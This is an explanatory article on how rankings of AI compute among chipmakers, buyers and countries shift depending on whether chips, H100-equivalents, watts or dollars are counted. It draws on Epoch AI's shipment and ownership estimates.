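# How the choice of unit changes company and country rankings of AI compute

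## What a ranking of AI compute counts

AI compute is the capacity of computer hardware to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built or sold mainly for neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has its Trainium line, and Huawei sells the Ascend series in China. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI hardware.

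Those 20 million chips vary widely in speed. In mid-2025 Nvidia was shipping both the B300, one of its fastest chips, and the H20, a chip it deliberately weakened for the Chinese market. One B300 is rated for as many operations per second as 17 H20s. Ranking companies or countries by AI compute therefore requires deciding how much each kind of chip should count. The usual units are chips, operations per second, watts and dollars. A ranking also depends on whose chips are counted and over what period, and rankings that look comparable often differ on those points too.

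### Four units

Counting chips is the simplest method, since every accelerator gets a weight of one, but what counts as one chip can be unclear. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation at 6 million GPUs. Huang was counting each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the figure as 3 million.

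Operations per second measure how much arithmetic a chip can do in a given time. A chip's specification sheet lists its peak rate, or rated FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), for each number format. Formats differ in how many bits each number takes up, and halving the bits usually doubles the rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipment estimates, expresses totals in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip's H100e is its rated 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion and its predecessor, the A100, at 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, the database uses the 16-bit rating. A chip's actual speed also depends on software, the links between chips and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory). A ranking can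 weight chips by memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s.

Watts measure the electricity that a fleet draws. For a single chip, the usual figure is its thermal design power (TDP), roughly the highest draw it can sustain. But a working chip also needs a server, network equipment and cooling, and published power totals vary in how much of that they include. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that adding the chip's share of a standard server brings this to 1,275 watts, and adding the remaining computing equipment brings it to about 1,450 watts, which is its IT power. Facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses, is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. Two companies' power totals are comparable only if they cover the same equipment and losses.

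A ranking in dollars compares what fleets cost. The narrowest measure multiplies the number of chips of each type by an estimated purchase price for the bare card or module, leaving out servers and buildings. The widest is capital expenditure (capex), which covers all of a company's spending on long-lived assets, including those unrelated to AI. Even the narrowest measure mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei charge outside customers a price that includes their own profit, whereas Google and Amazon have mostly paid a manufacturing partner for chips of their own design. Epoch AI points out that this makes the in-house chips look better in comparisons of computing power per dollar.

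### Owner, location and user

A ranking of companies by AI compute can count the chips each company owns or the chips it uses, and the two counts give very different results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, without a strict legal test of ownership, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. By that count, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no chips, because they rent nearly all their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

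Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by user rather than by owner. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order of the top two is uncertain, since the 90% interval for DeepMind alone runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The difference between use and ownership is much larger than that uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google as a whole owned around 5 million H100e, of which DeepMind used perhaps a third. OpenAI ranks near the bottom by ownership and first by use, though both lists are in H100e. A list that includes both Microsoft's owned chips and OpenAI's rented ones counts some hardware twice.

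A ranking of countries can also count chips by where they are located. Epoch AI lists Nscale, a British company, as the owner of a data centre at Sines in Portugal and Microsoft as its user, and puts the site's capacity at about 32,000 H100e in April 2026. Those chips count for Portugal in a ranking by location, for Britain in a ranking by owner and for the United States in a ranking by user. The same problem arises at a much larger scale with Stargate UAE, a campus that the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have a capacity of 2 million H100e in 2028.

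China's share also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a later estimate, based on customs and domestic production data, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which a ranking by use would have to count. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally permit such rentals.

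### Installed stock and yearly purchases

A ranking can cover every chip that a company has acquired or only one year's purchases. The two rankings are fairly similar when all companies' purchases grow quickly and at the same rate, but they differ more when a company speeds up or slows down its buying. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If purchases always grew at that pace, the latest year would account for 60% of all H100e ever bought, and the latest two years for 84%. A company that bought heavily in 2023 and then paused would fall quickly in a ranking by total H100e. It would fall more slowly in a ranking by number of chips, because part of the growth in H100e comes from more powerful chips.

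Epoch AI's shipment totals include retired chips and chips that have been delivered but are not yet running. The retired chips make little difference while the stock is growing so fast, but the chips not yet running matter more. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after the recorded sale. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-quarter delay makes the delivered stock nearly 60% larger than the running stock. A company that reports operating capacity can therefore look smaller than a rival whose total comes from shipments, even if both bought the same chips on the same dates.

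### How a change of unit reverses a ranking

Once an analyst has settled which chips to count, the arithmetic is the same in every unit:

fleet size = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × weight per chip)

The unit decides the weight. It is 1 for a chip count, the H100e rating for compute, the TDP for watts and the price for dollars. Dividing the fleet's size by its number of chips gives an average weight. Suppose company A has more chips than company B. B has more compute than A exactly when

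B's average H100e ÷ A's average H100e > A's chip count ÷ B's chip count

A rank reversal occurs when A is ahead in one unit and behind in the other. This happens only if B's advantage per chip exceeds A's lead in the number of chips.

In an invented example, Company A has 90,000 A100s and 10,000 H100s, while Company B has 30,000 H100s and 10,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that counts as 2.53 H100e. A has 2.5 times as many chips, 100,000 to B's 40,000. But A's chips add up to about 38,000 H100e, or 0.38 per chip, and B's add up to about 55,000, or 1.38 per chip. B has more compute because its chips are 3.6 times as powerful on average, which more than makes up for having fewer of them.

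A leads by chip count, power and cost, and B leads only in H100e. A's chips draw 43 megawatts at their TDP and B's draw 33. At Epoch AI's prices, A's chips cost $1.33 billion and B's cost $1.12 billion. A's totals are higher because it has 2.5 times as many chips, while B's average chip draws only 1.9 times as much power and costs only 2.1 times as much as A's.

The same test works for any two units, using each fleet's conversion rate between them. A has 1.3 times as many watts as B, but A's fleet needs about 1,120 watts per H100e and B's needs about 600, a ratio of 1.9. Because 1.9 exceeds 1.3, B ranks ahead of A in compute. Watts per H100e and dollars per H100e are therefore useful to know for each chip.

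Some rankings are the same in every unit. If two companies have the same mix of chips, their average weights are equal, so the company with more chips ranks higher in any unit. Company A also ranks above company B in any unit if it has at least as many chips of every type and more of some. A ranking can reverse only if the companies' mixes differ, and the more alike the chips are, the smaller the lead that a change of unit can overturn.

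### Weights for eleven accelerators

The first three columns of figures below come from the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's shipment data, and the last two are ratios of those figures. The Ascend ratings are averages over 2024 and 2025 shipments.

| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip | TDP (watts) | Estimated price | Watts per H100e | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.315 | 400 | $12,000 | 1,270 | $38,100 |
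| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 | 700 | $25,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.150 | 400 | $12,000 | 2,670 | $80,200 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 | $37,000 | 475 | $14,600 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 | $43,000 | 554 | $17,000 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.199 | 225 | $2,700 | 1,130 | $13,600 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.928 | 380 | $4,060 | 410 | $4,380 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 960 | $11,700 | 412 | $5,030 |
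| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.674 | 500 | $4,000 | 742 | $5,930 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.348 | 400 | $15,000 | 1,150 | $43,100 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.768 | 700 | $20,000 | 911 | $26,000 |

The H20 has the same TDP and estimated price as the A100 but less than half its rating. Fleets with equal numbers of each would therefore be the same size in chips, watts and dollars, but the A100 fleet would be 2.1 times as large in H100e. H20 buyers spent about $80,000 per H100e, some 18 times as much as Google did with the TPU v6e. The v6e has nearly the same rating as the H100, but it draws a little over half the power and costs about a sixth as much.

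Ranking companies by watts or by dollars gives similar results if they all buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's five chips in the table cost between $30 and $36 per watt of TDP, so an all-Nvidia fleet that leads another by 20% in one unit won't fall behind it in the other. The in-house chips, the TPUs and Trainium2, cost between $8 and $12 per watt, so a company that uses many of them will rank much lower by chip spending than by power.

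The TDP weights come from specifications, but the price weights are mostly estimates. Epoch AI puts the H20 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the B200 at $33,000 to $42,000. For TPUs, it models the cost of the components and adds a margin for Broadcom, which handles their production for Google. This gives $9,800 to $14,700 for the v7, though one outside research firm has put the price at only $8,000. Trainium2's $4,000 is an estimate from a single analyst firm, SemiAnalysis. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the v6e, the v7 and Trainium2 by dollars per H100e. The gap between those chips and Nvidia's is much more certain, because a B200 at the bottom of its price range still costs about $13,000 per H100e, while a v7 at the top of its range costs about $6,300.

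H100e ratings also leave out 4-bit arithmetic, where much of the B300's advantage over the B200 lies. The two chips are equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the ratings make the more expensive B300 look like the worse buy. A separate analysis by Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits they handle, and by that measure the B300 delivers about a third more per dollar than the B200.

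The ratings of Huawei's chips are even less certain. Published 16-bit ratings for variants of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it assumed the chip's 8-bit rating is about double its 16-bit rating, as with the 910B. If the 910C ran no faster with 8-bit numbers, its weight would fall from 0.77 to about 0.4 H100e, and every Chinese total that depends on it would shrink.

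## One set of chip shipments counted four ways

*AI Chip Sales* lets readers compare the same chips over the same months in different units. For every accelerator model and quarter, Epoch AI lists the estimated number of chips shipped and their total H100e, TDP and cost. The database first appeared on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It initially covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD.

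In the 28 January 2026 edition, the first three quarters of 2025 are the latest with complete data for all five companies. The fourth-quarter rows cover only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's shipments but all three months of Amazon's and Huawei's, so including them would inflate Amazon's and Huawei's shares of the total. The 2024 data lists a million of Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips without a TDP or a price, so a 2024 ranking would count those chips in two of the units and omit them from the other two.

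### How Epoch AI estimates shipments

Chip designers rarely publish shipment numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them for Nvidia, AMD and Google by dividing revenue by an estimated price. Nvidia, for example, had about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 per chip, that comes to about 297,000 chips. Roughly two of that quarter's three months fell in 2024, and the database lists about 201,000 B200s for the last quarter of 2024.

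Google doesn't report what it spends on TPUs, so the estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, including networking products. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. AMD reports revenue from accelerators and server processors together, so the split between them is partly a guess. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes accelerators brought in 25% to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue.

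For Amazon and Huawei, the estimates start from chip counts. Amazon had built two large campuses for Anthropic with an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total. The January figures follow *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which assumes that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, it combines outside estimates that disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025, mostly the newer 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them 910Cs. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000 and spread them evenly over the four quarters.

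According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals in the database span a factor of about two. Nvidia's are narrower, at roughly 15% either side for the B200, and its numbers are also the easiest to check. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI describes its intervals for Huawei as rough. The database has no intervals for Trainium2 or for any maker's cost totals.

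### January to September 2025 by maker

Three multiplications convert the chip count in each row of the database into the other three units. In the third quarter of 2025, Google received about 729,000 TPU v6e chips. At 0.928 H100e each, they add up to 677,000 H100e. At 380 watts each, their combined TDP is 277 megawatts, and at $4,059 each, they cost $2.96 billion. Repeating this for every chip and adding up the three quarters gives the totals below, with each maker's share of the five-maker total in brackets. The separate line for Amazon includes a later correction, and its shares are of the corrected total.

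| Maker | Chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.28 million (43%) | 5.97 million (62%) | 3,315 (60%) | $104.3 billion (77%) |
| Google | 2.07 million (27%) | 1.86 million (19%) | 822 (15%) | $8.9 billion (7%) |
| Amazon | 1.43 million (19%) | 0.96 million (10%) | 713 (13%) | $5.7 billion (4%) |
| Huawei | 0.60 million (8%) | 0.40 million (4%) | 375 (7%) | $11.3 billion (8%) |
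| AMD | 0.31 million (4%) | 0.47 million (5%) | 273 (5%) | $4.7 billion (3%) |
| All five | 7.68 million | 9.66 million | 5,498 | $134.8 billion |
| Amazon, corrected | 0.78 million (11%) | 0.52 million (6%) | 388 (7%) | $3.1 billion (2%) |

Nvidia ranks first in every unit, but its share ranges from 43% of the chips to 77% of the cost. The order of the other four depends on the unit. Huawei is fourth by chips and by power, fifth by H100e, and second by cost.

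Huawei ranks ahead of AMD in chips, watts and dollars but behind it in compute, because their average chips differ. Huawei shipped 1.9 times as many chips as AMD, but AMD's average chip is rated at 1.50 H100e, 2.3 times Huawei's 0.66, which puts AMD ahead in compute. AMD's average chip draws only 1.4 times as much power as Huawei's, so Huawei stays ahead in watts. Huawei's lead is larger in dollars than in chips because its average chip costs $18,750 at Epoch AI's prices and AMD's costs about $15,100.

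The reversal between Huawei and Google comes almost entirely from price. Google received 3.4 times as many chips as Huawei shipped, with 4.7 times as much compute. But the average TPU cost Google only about $4,300, partly because Google, unlike Huawei's customers, doesn't pay a chip designer's profit margin. If TPUs had cost as much per H100e as Nvidia's chips did on average, about $17,500, Google's total would have been $32.5 billion, a clear second place. The cost column fairly records what buyers paid, but it is a poor measure of how much hardware Google and Huawei each added.

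### Revised estimates and newer chips

The Amazon numbers in the January edition were much too high. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and on 23 March Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The new timeline has about 450,000 chips in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second. Splitting the second half evenly between its two quarters gives 775,000 for January to September, a little over half of the earlier figure. An even split agrees with Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which lists 221,000 H100e for Amazon in the fourth quarter, or about 328,000 chips.

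Since all of Amazon's chips in the 2025 data are one type, the correction lowers its totals by the same 46% in every unit. Amazon remains third by chips but drops behind AMD to last place by cost. Its lead over Huawei in power shrinks to 3%, and its lead over AMD in H100e shrinks to 12%. Both leads are too small to settle the order, because Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's disclosure leaves an error of perhaps 10% in the total, and the timing of the deliveries is also uncertain.

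Other revisions affect one unit much more than the rest. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and which TPU models Google had bought, and assumed an earlier switch to newer models. These changes raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but their number by only 5% and their cost by 3%. The totals above include these changes. Google's spending was already fairly well known from Broadcom's accounts, but how much computing power it bought was much less certain.

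Google's place in the comparison is also changing as its chips improve. The average TPU in the 2025 figures counts for 0.90 H100e, about half of Nvidia's average of 1.82. In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Counting chips instead of H100e made Google look larger relative to Nvidia in 2025, but that effect will weaken or disappear if Google keeps buying chips this powerful. The cost comparison may also change, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, and Epoch AI intends to use the average price that all buyers pay.

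### Chips sold openly to China

The same data can show how much of the world's new hardware went to China through legal sales. Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips make up nearly all of those sales. Epoch AI (2026) attributes every Ascend to a Chinese customer because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The H20 numbers are also well supported, since Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

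| January to September 2025 | Chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 533,000 | 80,000 | 213 | $6.4 billion |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 600,000 | 396,000 | 375 | $11.3 billion |
| Both | 1,133,000 | 476,000 | 588 | $17.6 billion |
| Share of all five makers' shipments | 14.7% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 13.1% |

China's share is three times as large in chips as in H100e. Correcting Amazon's count raises all four shares slightly, to 16.1%, 5.2%, 11.4% and 13.3%, and leaves that ratio about the same.

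The H20 is the main reason for the gap. It made up 6.9% of all chips in these nine months but only 0.8% of the compute, because of its low rating. If each H20 had been rated like an H100, China's share of H100e would have been 9.2%. The Ascends account for the rest, with 7.8% of the chips and 4.1% of the compute.

Whether Nvidia or Huawei was the larger supplier to China in early 2025 also depends on the unit. In the first quarter, Nvidia shipped 362,000 H20s and Huawei shipped 200,000 Ascends. Nvidia also led in power, by 145 to 125 megawatts, and in revenue, by $4.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Chinese buyers therefore still appeared to depend mainly on Nvidia by chip count or revenue, but Huawei supplied more than twice as much rated compute, with 132,000 H100e to Nvidia's 54,000.

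This reversal is well supported, because the two suppliers' ranges don't overlap in chips or in H100e. Even if the 910C's uncertain 8-bit rating were only about half as high, the Ascends would still come to about 77,000 H100e. Nvidia's lead in power is less certain because the power ranges overlap.

The trend over the year also depends on the unit. The US government banned H20 exports in April 2025, and deliveries fell to almost nothing by the third quarter. China's share of chips dropped from 22% in the first quarter to 8% in the third, while its share of H100e dropped from 6.9% to 3.5%. The ban removed many chips that had contributed little rated compute. The rest of the decline in H100e share came mostly from the growth of shipments elsewhere. Huawei's output may have risen during the year, but the figures divide it evenly across quarters, so they would not show an increase.

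### Testing the reversals against the error ranges

Huawei and AMD are the pair most likely to swap ranks because of an estimation error. The ranges below come from separately adding up the low ends and the high ends of each chip's quarterly 90% intervals. They are very wide because this method assumes that a maker's estimates are all too low or all too high.

| January to September 2025 | Huawei | AMD |
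|---|---|---|
| Chips | 600,000 (488,000 to 725,000) | 313,000 (205,000 to 458,000) |
| H100e | 396,000 (327,000 to 480,000) | 468,000 (309,000 to 679,000) |
| TDP (megawatts) | 375 (308 to 447) | 273 (177 to 402) |
| Cost | $11.3 billion (no interval) | $4.7 billion (no interval) |

Huawei leads by number of chips throughout these wide ranges. Only the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascends a year, or about 150,000 in nine months, would overturn that lead. Huawei's lead in power is also fairly secure. The two companies' power ranges overlap, but if the errors for AMD's various chips were independent, AMD's range would shrink to about 239 to 318 megawatts and barely overlap Huawei's.

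AMD is probably ahead of Huawei in H100e. If AMD's errors were independent, its range would shrink to about 412,000 to 542,000 H100e, which still overlaps with Huawei's. Assuming normally distributed errors, the chance that AMD shipped more compute is between 70% and 90%, depending on how strongly AMD's errors are correlated.

Most of the uncertainties not included in those intervals favour AMD. Huawei's total would fall to about 290,000 H100e with Bernstein's volumes, and to about 230,000 with the 910C's rating halved. Even SemiAnalysis's higher count gives Huawei only 414,000. But AMD fell behind Huawei in the second quarter of 2025, when demand for its MI325X was weak and new export controls blocked its chip for China. By the fourth quarter AMD was well ahead, with 226,000 H100e to Huawei's 132,000 in Voronoi's figures.

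The order of two estimates can be more certain than their overlapping ranges suggest. Google's shipments rose from 627,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2025 to 796,000 in the third. The summed ranges, 479,000 to 782,000 and 578,000 to 1,037,000, overlap heavily, but both estimates rely on the same assumption about Broadcom's profit margin. If the margin were 65% instead of 60%, TPUs would cost Google 14% more, and the same spending would have bought 12.5% fewer chips in each quarter, so the third quarter would still be 27% ahead of the second.

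To judge an order, an analyst needs the error in the difference between two estimates, A and B:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the same errors affect both estimates. Suppose that A is 100 and B is 85, each with a 90% interval of plus or minus 20. If the errors are independent, the difference is 15 plus or minus 28, and B could easily be larger. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is 15 plus or minus 9, and A is almost certainly ahead. Estimates for two companies that buy from Nvidia are similarly correlated, because an error in Nvidia's average price raises or lowers both. The estimates for Huawei and AMD share hardly any inputs, so the overlap between their intervals is a real reason to doubt which is ahead.

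Shared errors can also make a ranking less certain. Nvidia's revenue is known, so any revenue that Epoch AI wrongly assigns to Hopper is missing from Blackwell. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's Hopper count is higher than Huang's and its Blackwell count is lower. The error has little effect on Nvidia's rank, because raising the Blackwell count by 18% to match Huang's would increase Nvidia's share of H100e only from 62% to about 65%.

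Huawei's second place by cost is the least certain of the reversals. For Nvidia, Google and AMD, the database divides revenue by price to get the number of chips, then multiplies by nearly the same price to get the cost, so an error in the price mostly cancels out. If B200s sold for 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia shipped 11% more of them for the same total cost. Huawei's cost is an analyst-based chip count multiplied by assumed prices, so an error in either carries over in full.

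Huawei would fall behind Google by cost if its average chip price were below about $14,900, 21% less than Epoch AI's figures imply, or if its chip count were 21% lower. At the assumed prices, Bernstein's volumes give Huawei $9.2 billion, barely above Google's $8.9 billion. The Commerce Department's figure gives Huawei $3 billion at most, which would put it last among the five makers. Huawei's lead over AMD by cost is safer, since Huawei's total would have to fall by 58% to erase it.

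### Chips missing from the totals

The five-maker total leaves out several kinds of chips, and adding some of them would change the total in one unit much more than in another. Smuggled chips, however, are already in Nvidia's total and are missing only from China's share. Smugglers have reason to prefer the powerful chips that Nvidia can't legally sell in China, so counting these chips as China's could raise its share of compute more than its share of chips. For example, 100,000 smuggled B200s would add 1.3 percentage points to China's share of chips and 2.6 points to its share of H100e.

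Smaller Chinese makers have the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head shipped 256,000 chips, while Baidu's subsidiary Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon shipped 116,000 each. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon to its database, with about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025 at 0.26 H100e each. If all three companies' chips were about as powerful as the Siyuan 590, and three-quarters of them shipped by September, they would raise China's share of chips from 14.7% to 18.6%, but its share of H100e only from 4.9% to 5.9%.

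The chip count for China may be off by much more than that. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei 812,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 800,000 for 2025, but describes this as nearly 20% of the Chinese market. That implies a market of about 4 million accelerators, more than 2 million of them from Nvidia, while Epoch AI's data has only 533,000 H20s. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards and lower-grade data-centre cards such as the L40. Counting them would greatly increase China's share of chips, but would probably change its share of compute less. AMD's sales in China are also unclear. Tom's Hardware lists 160,000 units, while Epoch AI isn't sure that AMD's China-specific chip ever shipped in large numbers.

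Meta and Microsoft also design chips for their own use, though Epoch AI says they make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, so Meta might come close to AMD in number of chips but count for very little in H100e. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI also leaves out Intel's Gaudi line and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It thinks the omitted makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That upper limit is small compared with Nvidia's lead but larger than the share of either Huawei or AMD.

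## Rankings from purchase tallies and ownership estimates

Shipment data shows how many chips each maker sold, but ranking buyers also requires an estimate of who received them. In December 2024 the research firm Omdia published such an estimate for Nvidia's Hopper chips. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 that year, more than twice as many as anyone else, as Confino reported in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (2024). ByteDance and Tencent followed with about 230,000 each, then Meta with 224,000. The trade publication DCD lists about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. Omdia also estimated 125,000 for Oracle.

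### Hopper purchases in 2024

Omdia's list counts every Hopper as one chip, but US export rules limited the Chinese companies to weakened versions, which heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* lists as the H800 and the H20. The H800 has the same rating as the H100, so it matters a great deal whether they bought H800s or H20s. The US government banned H800 exports in October 2023, and Epoch AI records no H800 shipments in 2024. It estimates that Nvidia shipped about 963,000 H20s that year, more than twice the number of Hoppers that ByteDance and Tencent bought between them.

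The figures below assume that every chip the two Chinese companies bought was an H20 and that all the other chips were H100s or H200s, which have the same rating as each other. The ratings, TDPs and prices are the same as in the earlier sections.

| Buyer | Hopper chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 | 340 | $12.1 billion |
| ByteDance | 230,000 | 34,000 | 92 | $2.8 billion |
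| Tencent | 230,000 | 34,000 | 92 | $2.8 billion |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 | 157 | $5.6 billion |
| xAI and Tesla | 200,000 | 200,000 | 140 | $5.0 billion |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 | 137 | $4.9 billion |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 | 118 | $4.2 billion |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 125,000 | 88 | $3.1 billion |

Microsoft ranks first in every unit, but ByteDance and Tencent drop from joint second by chip count to joint last by H100e and by dollars. By watts, they rank ahead of only Oracle. Google bought 61,000 fewer chips than either of them but about five times as much rated compute. Their gap with Google would be smaller in a ranking by memory bandwidth, because their H20 chips are better at running models than the compute rating alone would indicate.

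The two companies may also have obtained some unrestricted chips. If a share *s* of ByteDance's 230,000 chips were H100-class and the rest were H20s, its total would match Google's when

230,000 × (*s* + 0.15 × (1 − *s*)) = 169,000

This gives an *s* of about 69%. ByteDance would need about 46% to match Oracle and 97% to match Meta. ByteDance and Tencent would have needed about 317,000 H100-class chips between them for both to match Google. Grunewald and Fist, whose estimate Epoch AI cites, put the number of A100s and H100s smuggled into China in 2024 at over 100,000 across all buyers. That estimate is very uncertain, but for both companies to match Google, the true number would have to be about three times as high and all of the chips would have to have gone to them. Their fall in the ranking is therefore fairly robust, even if some of their chips were better than H20s.

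The order of Meta and the two Chinese companies by number of chips is much less certain, because only 6,000 chips separate them and the Chinese totals are rounded. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. That many would have put it clearly second, but Meta never confirmed whether it bought them. Omdia's figures may also cover only part of the year, since they came out before it ended and add up to much less than Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales.

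### AMD and in-house chips

A ranking by Hopper purchases favours companies that rely on Nvidia. Omdia also counted AMD's MI300 chips and the chips that companies designed themselves, and the four largest US technology companies rank in a different order when these are included.

| Buyer | Nvidia Hopper | AMD MI300 | In-house | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | 1.5 million | 1.90 million |
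| Google | 169,000 | none listed | 1.5 million | 1.67 million |
| Amazon | 196,000 | none listed | 1.3 million | 1.50 million |
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 | 0.78 million |

Microsoft goes from first to last, with less than half as many chips as Meta, because it had deployed far fewer chips of its own design than the other three.

Converting the tally to H100e moves Microsoft back up. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1.32 H100e, so Microsoft's purchases from Nvidia and AMD come to about 612,000 H100e. Meta's come to 453,000, with slightly more than half from AMD. The average TPU shipped in 2024 was equivalent to only 0.33 H100e, so Google's 1.5 million TPUs and its Hoppers add up to about 669,000. Epoch AI interprets Omdia's figure of 1.3 million for Amazon as perhaps 300,000 Trainium2 chips and a million older ones. Counting the older chips as 0.19 H100e each brings Amazon's total to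 about 590,000.

Those totals leave out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips, which have no weight in Epoch AI's data. If Google had 1.5 million TPUs, as those totals assume, Microsoft would overtake it if each Maia counted for more than 0.29 H100e. Epoch AI's shipment data has 2.19 million TPUs for 2024, which raises Google's total to about 897,000 H100e. Microsoft's total would be lower than that even if a Maia were as fast as an H100, and heise online describes all the in-house chips as slower than Hoppers. Google was therefore probably first in compute, with Microsoft second.

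Meta's 1.5 million MTIA chips probably added little to its total compute. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, or about $660 for each of those chips, while Google was paying about $2,700 for a TPU v5e. If Meta got as much compute per dollar as Google did with the v5e, its MTIA chips would provide about 73,000 H100e. Meta's total would then be around 526,000 H100e, probably the lowest of the four, though it has the most chips.

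Even the order by number of chips depends on in-house counts that later disclosures have cast doubt on. In March 2026, Meta disclosed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, well below Omdia's figure for 2024. Meta needs at least 384,000 of them to stay ahead of Microsoft. The count of older Amazon chips is just as uncertain, because SemiAnalysis's production figures suggest there were only about 200,000 in 2024. Amazon would then have about 700,000 chips in all, fewer than Microsoft. Of the three companies that pass Microsoft in the full tally, only Google is clearly ahead.

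### How Nvidia's sales are divided among owners

Omdia's tally covers a single year and leaves out the roughly 200,000 B200s that Nvidia shipped at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's ownership data covers all the major chip types from 2022 to the end of 2025. TPUs and Trainium chips are easy to assign to owners, since Google and Amazon owned all of them in that period. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company sells to many customers, often through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

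Nvidia does not disclose how much each of its largest customers buys, but it regularly reports their combined share of its data-centre revenue. In most quarters of 2025, "large cloud service providers" made up about half of that revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia instead said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over half, and a remark by its finance chief about the "top five" customers implies that this group also includes Meta. Since adding Meta left the total at roughly half, the other four companies' share fell.

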